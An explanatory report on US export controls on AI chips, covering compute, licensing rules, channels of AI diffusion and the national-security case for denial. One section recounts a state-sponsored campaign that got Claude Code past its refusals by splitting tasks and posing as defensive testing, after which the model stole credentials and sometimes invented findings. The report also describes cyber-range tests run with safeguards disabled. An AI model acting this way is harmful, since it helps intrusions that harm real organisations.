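# The Spread of AI Capability and the National-Security Argument for Denying Frontier Compute to Non-Aligned States

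## The basics of AI chips and export licences

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who abroad may buy the specialised processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The most important controls are those of the United States, which has required licences for sales of such chips to China since October 2022. It has since widened the rules to cover many other countries and, from November 2026, some chips that foreign customers rent instead of buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, officially justified them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on the grounds that advanced chips help states develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all of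 these. How well licences can serve that purpose depends on what the chips do, who can make them, and how far American law applies to them once they leave the factory.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They measure it by the total number of arithmetic operations or, more roughly, by the number of chips.

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for multiplying an input through them to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer runs text or images through the model, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips multiply a user's question through them to produce an answer. *The US AI Diffusion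 Rule* (2025), an explainer from Australia's United States Studies Centre, describes the weights as the model's "learned intelligence". Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

Frontier compute is computing power on the scale needed to train the most capable models of the day or to run them in large numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need some 320 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them would need about twelve days at peak speed, but considerably longer in practice, because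 chips spend much of their time waiting for data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the training compute of leading systems has doubled roughly every six months. A stock of chips that counts as frontier compute this year may therefore no longer count as such in three years.

Inference makes different demands on the hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs 35 of them just to load the model. The chips must then read weights from memory repeatedly as they generate an answer, which is why Nvidia advertises the speed of the H100's memory (3.35 terabytes a second) and of its links to neighbouring chips (900 gigabytes a second) as well as its arithmetic speed. Small models can run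 on a laptop, but large ones need many fast processors with fast memory and fast links between them, and a company that serves millions of users needs many sets of this equipment.

Nvidia sells the same H100 for training AI models and for running them. An exporter who wants a foreign customer to run models but not train them therefore can't rely on the choice of chip, and has to limit the number of chips or monitor how the customer uses them.

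Governments could in principle control data, algorithms or weights rather than compute. Ansari gives the usual reasons for preferring compute. Large training runs need buildings and electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can withhold them. Operations can be counted, so regulators can write a number into a rule. The argument about withholding is strongest at the moment of sale. Export controls assume that someone can check where a chip goes afterwards and who uses it, but Ansari finds that the controls themselves provide no way to do this.

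### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips in question, and AMD, another American company, is its nearest commercial rival. Neither makes its own chips, and both rely on TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, for their leading products. TSMC depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company and the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Each of these steps takes huge investment and decades of know-how, and at several only one or two firms have kept up.

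Denial is conceivable only because of this concentration. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once described the United States and a few democratic allies as the sole producers of advanced chips and of many inputs needed to make them. That description now needs qualifying because the Chinese company Huawei sells its own AI chips, called Ascend, though the most advanced production remains outside China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Dutch government's refusal to let ASML export its extreme ultraviolet machines should in principle shut China out of the two most advanced generations of chipmaking.

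It was a Dutch decision, however. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control chokepoints in the supply chain, and CSIS (2025) concludes that the success of American controls depends on what those governments do. The United States is strongest in chip design, design software and several kinds of factory equipment, and its legal reach over foreign factories is based on those strengths.

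Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's frontier computing power. Nearly every other government that wants frontier compute has to buy or rent it from somebody else.

### How an export licence works

The legal basis for US controls on AI chips is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed in August 2018. It lets the executive branch list sensitive items and forbid anyone to export or transfer them without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations. AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.

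An exporter with an order from abroad checks the item against the control list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most goods don't need a licence. Even for China, the US government restricts only a small percentage of technology exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. If the order needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other government departments. Applications took an average of 38 days in 2023, the United States Studies Centre reports.

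A firm's chance of getting a licence depends largely on the review policy that BIS has announced for its kind of case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless they find a reason to grant it, and few firms apply. Case-by-case review falls between the two. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, with conditions attached. The H200 is a close relative of the H100 with more and faster memory. Exporters still needed a licence, and BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year.

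The Act covers shipments out of the United States, re-exports of controlled items from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. If a distributor in Singapore buys servers from California and sends them on to Shanghai, the second shipment needs an American licence just as a direct sale to Shanghai would, even if no American takes part.

Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. If the parent is headquartered in China, a subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany counts as a Chinese buyer for licensing purposes. BIS repeated this rule in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after exporters asked whether it still applied.

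These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods of American origin, since TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US jurisdiction to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself such a product. Leading chip factories all use American tools and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip they make. BIS used the rule in August 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips, and again in 2022 against Russia. The version for AI chips originally applied to a limited set of destinations and now applies worldwide. Foreign manufacturers have a strong reason to comply because they risk losing their own access to American technology if they don't, but this pressure can irritate the allied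 governments whose companies have to obey the rule.

### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS needs a way to decide which chips are powerful enough to control, and it uses a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it for each processing unit on a chip, and adds the units together:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. The formula doubles this number because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers already quote speeds in operations, so the formula reduces to trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers.

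Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts chips that work at different levels of precision on one scale. A chip can usually perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the multiplication cancels the difference. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Either way, its TPP is 4,800, which is also the main threshold for export controls.

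For the H100, Nvidia's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. An asterisk beside the entry marks it as a figure "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic where the model's weights are zero. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that sparse figures can mislead, since the method tends to make a model less accurate and takes extra work in training. BIS counts only the dense rate, in which the chip performs every multiplication. On the H100 the dense rate is half the advertised one, or 1,979 trillion operations a second, so

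TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The 16-bit figures give the same result. At 64 bits, the precision scientists use for physical simulation, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second, which gives about 4,300. BIS uses the highest value across all precisions, so the H100 is rated at about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

A second test covers smaller chips, which a buyer could combine to make up for their size. It divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 still falls under the strictest controls if the result is 5.92 or more, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less.

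TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. Memory speed also matters a great deal for inference, so two chips with the same TPP can differ widely in how fast they serve a large model. The January 2026 rule on the H200 partly accounted for this. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second as well as a TPP below 21,000.

### Allies, middle states and embargoed states

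American rules treat destinations very differently, and for most purposes the world divides into three groups.

Buyers in close allies, such as Britain, Japan, Australia and the Netherlands, can generally buy AI chips without a licence, unless they belong to a company from a state under a US arms embargo. The regulations list the embargoed states, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as Country Group D:5. BIS rejects licence applications for these states by default. It treats Macau in the same way and counts Hong Kong as part of China.

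Middle states, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, India and Brazil, are neither close allies nor under embargo, and no single policy covers them. The Gulf monarchies came under the licence requirement in 2023, with a presumption of approval for buyers that had no parent company in an embargoed state. Malaysia and Brazil came under it only in November 2026. Middle states are the hard cases for the policy because many have money or cheap energy to offer, and many trade heavily with both the United States and China.

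"Non-aligned" here covers both middle states and embargoed states. It does not refer to the Non-Aligned Movement, the Cold War grouping that still exists. The term is open to dispute because it sorts countries by how closely they align with Washington, which is not how most of them would describe themselves, and because it groups Brazil with North Korea. The United States Studies Centre calls Saudi Arabia and the Emirates "not adversaries". Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which places Britain and Japan beside Malaysia. The boundary of the allied group is also uncertain. In January 2025 BIS put Portugal, a founding member of NATO, in the same tier as most of the middle states.

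### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In October 2023 it rewrote the chip test around TPP and extended the chip controls to more countries. On 2 December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, as CSIS describes in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. On 15 January 2025, still under the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The Trump administration restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, on 15 April 2025, but agreed in July to license it. On 13 May it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. On 15 January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for the H200 in China, and on 31 May it confirmed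 that the headquarters test still applied. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), using "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier rules had "AI". The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule requires a licence for large-scale renting of chips to companies from embargoed states, adds five middle states to the list of controlled destinations, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

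## How AI capability spreads from one state to another

Until 2026, American licence requirements applied in practice to chips and chipmaking equipment. A state that wants advanced AI can also rent chips in a foreign data centre, pay to use a finished model, download or steal a model's weights, train its own model on the answers of a better one, or hire experienced people and read published research. These channels differ in what the recipient can do, how much the supplier can see, and whether the supplier can take the capability back.

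| Channel | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can see | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased chips | Train, adapt and run any model | The sale, but little afterwards | Hardly; it can refuse further orders |
| Remote access to chips | Train, adapt and run any model while the contract lasts | The paying customer, the number of chips and the hours, but usually not the work itself | Yes for the chips, no for a model already trained on them |
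| Paid use of a finished model | Get answers and have the model carry out tasks | The requests | Yes, within days |
| Published weights | Run and adapt that model on its own chips | Downloads at most | No |
| Stolen weights | Run and adapt that model on its own chips | Possibly nothing | No |
| Distillation | Train a cheaper model that imitates a stronger one | The queries, but not always their purpose | No; it can only close the accounts |
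| People and publications | Learn methods and avoid other people's mistakes | Publications fully, movements of people partly | No |

Renting chips gives a state almost as much technical freedom as owning them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can use AI chips in Malaysia or elsewhere over a network without possessing them. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), American officials feared that Chinese institutions were using chips abroad this way, or were building data centres there through shell companies, so in 2023 they began to require licences for chip exports to the Gulf states. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI still described Chinese use of cloud chips outside China as generally permitted. An operator can end a rental contract quickly,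 but the customer may already have copied the weights of a model it trained there.

A supplier keeps the most control when customers pay to use its finished model. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI. Much of that use consists of sending requests to a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can check them for abuse. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A few of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic detected them.

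Withdrawing access can also cause a lot of collateral damage. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off its two most advanced models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model without the developer's help and train away its safeguards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The diffusion rule would have required licences for the most powerful closed weights, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that it did not restrict open weights. However, a copy of the weights doesn't include the training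 data or the skill to build a successor, and its holder still needs chips to run the model.

In distillation, a developer pays for access to a stronger model, asks it a very large number of questions, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can reproduce much of the stronger model's behaviour, at least on the kinds of question asked, without repeating the research that went into it. The developer still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. The supplier can see the questions, but they can look like ordinary heavy use, particularly if the developer spreads them over many accounts.

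Knowledge also spreads through papers and the people who wrote them. Engineers who change employers bring their memory of failed experiments, which papers mostly leave out. Other countries are also sources of this knowledge, not just the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. A government that tried to stop this exchange would cut its own researchers off from a large part of the field.

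### Why controls aim at hardware

An exporter can count chips and record their serial numbers. Only one party at a time can use a chip's full capacity, so a processor running a job in Texas isn't available for another in Shanghai. Chips also fail and become outdated. A training method or a file of weights has none of these properties. Its owner still has it after a thief copies it, and the copy works as well as the original.

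Counting AI chips is practical because they come from few factories and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett examines whether governments could one day halt dangerous AI development everywhere. That aim is far more ambitious than denying chips to certain states, but both depend on knowing where the chips are. Barnett concludes that governments could track new production considerably more easily than chips that manufacturers have already sold. This favours control at the point of export, and it also means that a mistaken sale is hard to put right.

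Refusing to supply chips to a state has a greater effect when chips are scarce. Chip production now limits how fast companies can build AI data centres, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Any chip that goes to one buyer is therefore unavailable to others.

A state's existing stock of AI chips also quickly becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate, a state that holds 1 per cent of it and buys nothing more will hold 0.4 per cent after one year and 0.16 per cent after two, even if none of its chips break.

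Chip controls limit the training of models much more than their use. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that Nvidia sells) to train, but only a cluster of a few to run. A government that already has the weights therefore needs only a small shipment of chips to run the model, and a small shipment is far easier to hide than a large one. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

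### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest estimate by country, based on customs records and domestic production figures. It estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves some 18 per cent for the rest of the world.

Woodward and Rogoyski take their figure of 90 per cent for the two countries together from CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. CNAS took it from a survey of computing clusters that Epoch AI published in June 2025. The 82 per cent estimate counts chips by destination instead of clusters, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that computing power has spread.

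Both figures concern location, which doesn't show who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their chips are outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them and leaves out chips smuggled into China, so it understates what Chinese organisations hold.

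Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find a similar split across the AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the positions tracked in the report, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Companies headquartered in Vietnam hold one position, while four activities take place there. They argue that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself. An American company's data centre in a middle state depends on that state's electricity and courts, while the company decides who may use the chips.

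Several close American allies have little AI computing power. All the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to contain less than a single site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known major AI cluster in operation.

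The same paper ranks countries by how profitably a company could build a data centre there. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest, largely because projects there are finished fastest. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than a doubling of its electricity price. If war in the Middle East delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half, the country would drop to fourth. Still, if investors decided, a good deal of new frontier compute would go to a middle state before it went to Germany.

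Many governments have recognised that they have little AI capability and are funding projects to build more. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 "sovereign AI" projects as of June 2026, meaning government-backed projects that tie public investment in computing, models or data to national strategic interests. They span 67 countries, up from 16 countries in 2023, but 40 per cent of the 67 have just one project. Spending is even more concentrated, with the Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total, although CNAS warns that its totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

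Most of these projects change the form of dependence on the United States more than they reduce it. More than three-fifths of the computing and model projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia alone supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid renting from American cloud companies still depends on permission to import chips. It does gain privacy and some protection against a sudden cut-off, because the supplier can't easily disable chips it has already delivered.

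### What a state needs at each level

Running somebody else's model is the easiest level to reach. A ministry that wants a large open-weight model for its own staff needs a few dozen chips, as the Kimi K3 example showed. Serving a whole population takes many more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over that year, it used roughly half its compute to serve around a billion people. At that crude ratio, a country with ten million users would need close to 9,000 H100s. Woodward and Rogoyski think small and middle powers can achieve this kind of sovereignty, which is control over where and how models run.

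Adapting a model, or fine-tuning it, means training it a little further on a smaller body of material, such as texts in a national language or the records of a health service. This takes far less computing than building a model, but it requires engineers and local data, which someone must collect and clean. Only 9 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index are data projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. By CNAS's count, Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates.

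Some governments pay for models trained from scratch, mainly because they fear losing access to foreign ones. Such models make up about 40 per cent of the model projects that CNAS tracks, and all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, and its version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models does.

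A South Korean model called A.X K1 gives an idea of the hardware involved at this level. CNAS records that a group of companies led by SK Telecom trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 of Nvidia's H200 chips over about 73 days. The model has 519 billion weights, of which it uses 33 billion at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Engineers usually estimate training compute as six operations for each active weight and each token:

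6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is about a fifth of the European Union's threshold. A middle state with a few thousand chips and a good team could do the same.

Almost no one can train AI models at the frontier. The five American developers that Epoch AI covers each used the equivalent of between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. The number of chips in the final training run understates what a newcomer would need, because most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. A state that acquired 100,000 chips could repeat a known training method at large scale, but would have little compute left to find a better one.

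A country's total AI compute is a poor guide to its frontier capability. Much of the world's AI compute goes to other uses, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos, and Epoch AI finds that a large amount of it lies outside the top frontier laboratories.

### Money and organisation

A state can possess a technology without using it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argued that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. His adoption-capacity theory predicts how far an innovation will spread, and who will gain from it, based on how much money and organisational change it requires.

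Horowitz tested the theory on nuclear weapons, aircraft carriers and suicide bombing. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive but require fairly little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and other states. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on them and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established organisation to absorb. *The Diffusion of Military Power* uses this to explain why the Provisional IRA, an older and more settled group, never adopted it while al-Qaeda did.

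A state that invents a technology must still meet the second requirement. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used the planes mainly as spotters because it was committed to the battleship. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. Software spreads faster than hardware, and technology with a commercial market spreads faster than purely military technology, so AI should spread quickly. But if the hardware for training remained too expensive for companies in most countries, Horowitz expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

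Eight years later, that is a fair description of frontier training, while open-weight models have spread much as ordinary software does. Horowitz also expected running a finished algorithm to take far less computing power than training it. This still holds for a single copy of a model, but it describes the industry as a whole less well, because serving customers takes about half of a leading developer's compute.

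The organisational side of the theory also applies to AI. An armed force can adopt software that sorts drone footage without changing anyone's career. But replacing a few expensive aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten the standing of the pilots who run the air force, and Horowitz expects them to resist. A country's army may be unable to use the skills of excellent programmers in its private companies.

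The United Arab Emirates is a nearly pure example of a rich state with few engineers of its own. Horowitz observed that wealthy countries with small populations have a particular reason to want military AI, because it lets them substitute capital for soldiers. The Emirates can pay for the hardware and has bought much of the expertise from outside. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is a $3.54 billion project with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. CNAS lists Oracle as its operator and Deloitte as the firm putting it into service, alongside the Emirati company G42. This arrangement gives the United States a good view of what happens in the data centre. It also makes a US refusal to supply them very effective, because the state would lose the chips and the people who run them at the same time.

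India is the opposite case, a much poorer country with a very large number of software engineers. It has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and is one of the few countries running programmes for computing, models and data. But it lacks hardware, and low wages or cheap electricity don't make up for that. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper that models 85 countries, finds that the cost of producing compute differs between them by only 12 to 20 per cent, because hardware is most of the cost and sells at a world price.

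Refusing chips to a country like India would withhold the one input it can't supply itself. Such a country is also the best placed to work around the refusal, because its engineers can adapt open weights, distil foreign models and apply published methods. Denying hardware should therefore constrain a rich state with few engineers more than a poorer state with many. Of the main inputs to frontier AI, China finds chips the hardest to get. It has plenty of money and engineers, but its share of the world's AI compute, about 10 per cent, is small relative to its research output.

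## The security argument for denying compute

The Biden administration explained its security reasons for restricting chip exports in a January 2025 White House fact sheet published with the diffusion rule. The administration warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and aid mass surveillance. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the ability to develop and run the most capable systems, in case AI brought economic and military breakthroughs.

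The full argument has three premises and a conclusion, and evidence could overturn any of them.

1. Frontier AI gives a state serious military, cyber or weapons capability. This would be false if the best models added little to what competent people can already do with ordinary tools and freely available models.
2. A state needs a large amount of compute to get that capability. This would be false if it could get the same capability by paying for a foreign model, copying a model's weights, or training on a few thousand chips.
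3. The United States and its partners control the supply of that compute. This would be false if a buyer they refused could find comparable chips elsewhere in similar numbers, or if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan stopped cooperating.
4. Denial therefore preserves a lead, or prevents a harm, that is worth more than denial costs. This would be false if the refused state caught up before anyone made use of the lead, if the harm came by another route, or if the United States lost more in sales and alliances than it gained in security.

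Preserving a lead and preventing a harm are different aims. The United States has a lead over China as long as its models are better, no matter how good China's become. But if a Chinese model can break into a hospital's network, a better model in California doesn't help the hospital. Controls that kept China a year behind would preserve the US lead, but they would only delay that kind of harm.

### What frontier models can do

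The best public evidence that frontier AI is dangerous comes from cyber attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The human operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and built software that passed instructions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so the operators split the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm.

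Claude then inspected the targets' systems, picked out the most valuable databases, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, and collected usernames and passwords. It copied out private data, sorted it by intelligence value, and recorded the stolen credentials for the next stage. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings. Woodward and Rogoyski add that independent analysts found the attackers' tools unsophisticated and largely open-source. The novelty was in how the operators coordinated these tools and how much work they got done.

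The operators didn't need their own AI chips because they used an American company's model on that company's servers, almost three years after the United States had restricted chip sales to China. The episode supports the premise that frontier AI is dangerous, but counts against the premise that an attacker needs large amounts of compute. Anthropic stopped the campaign by closing accounts. A defender of chip controls could fairly reply that Anthropic could do this only because the group depended on its service, and that no supplier would have been monitoring the group if it had run an equally good model on its own chips.

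Models have improved a great deal since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

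Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much better-protected network. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing and building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path put there for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

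AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are better evidence of what the developer, or a thief with the weights, could do than of what ordinary customers could do. The network also had no active defenders, which a state attacking a well-run bank would face, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

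It matters for chip controls whether only frontier models have this capability or any reasonably good model does. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the top American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one. At least in mid-2026, frontier models were well ahead on the hardest tasks.

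Most real attackers don't attempt the hardest tasks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Denying a state frontier chips does little to stop these attacks, because the attackers already have the models they need.

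There is less public evidence on weapons and surveillance. The White House fact sheet asserts that "countries of concern" already use AI, including American AI, for these purposes, but it gives no examples. Governments may hold classified evidence. Outsiders can check the argument against measured results on hacking, but on weapons of mass destruction they have mostly official assurances.

### How much compute the danger requires

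The second premise is much more plausible for training a frontier model than for using one. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 operations to train GPT-2 and about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, a 10,000-fold increase. Another increase of that size is possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Very few states could assemble that much compute in secret or buy it from a minor supplier.

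Belfield assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if they didn't. Large algorithmic improvements would also make the proposals much less attractive, because a state could reach dangerous capability with less hardware. So would methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, because the hardware would be easier to hide.

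Using a finished model costs far less than training one. At AISI's median price of $168 per network, thirty attempts on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $5,000. This estimate is crude because real targets have defenders and an attacker would fail many times, but even a cost a hundred times higher would be only half a million dollars. If a state obtains such a model without training it, chip controls can only limit how many copies the state runs at once.

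### Four threats from non-aligned states

A non-aligned state could endanger the United States in at least four ways, and denying it chips would work better against some than others, though officials tend to speak of "risk" from such states in general terms.

A government may itself misuse AI to attack other countries, develop weapons or spy on its own citizens. For an embargoed state such as North Korea, refusing chips is the obvious control, because no promise about use would be credible. In a middle state, the right control depends on the type of misuse. Training a frontier model for cyber attacks takes a very large cluster, so limiting the number of chips would help. Sorting camera footage or reading private messages takes far fewer chips, and a limit that left enough for hospitals and banks would also leave enough for the secret police. Controlling surveillance therefore requires conditions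 on use and some way to check them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the diffusion rule required companies in middle states to give assurances, if they wanted more chips, that they would not use them to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance.

A middle state with no hostile plans may still be a conduit to an embargoed one. A local company can resell its chips or rent them to a Chinese customer, as has happened in several third countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reports that the rule's designers also worried that a subsidiary abroad could train a very large model and send the weights to China. Governments can address these risks by checking who the customers are and where the chips are located. A government that can't make such checks can limit the total number of chips entering a country, which leaves fewer to leak but also turns away honest buyers.

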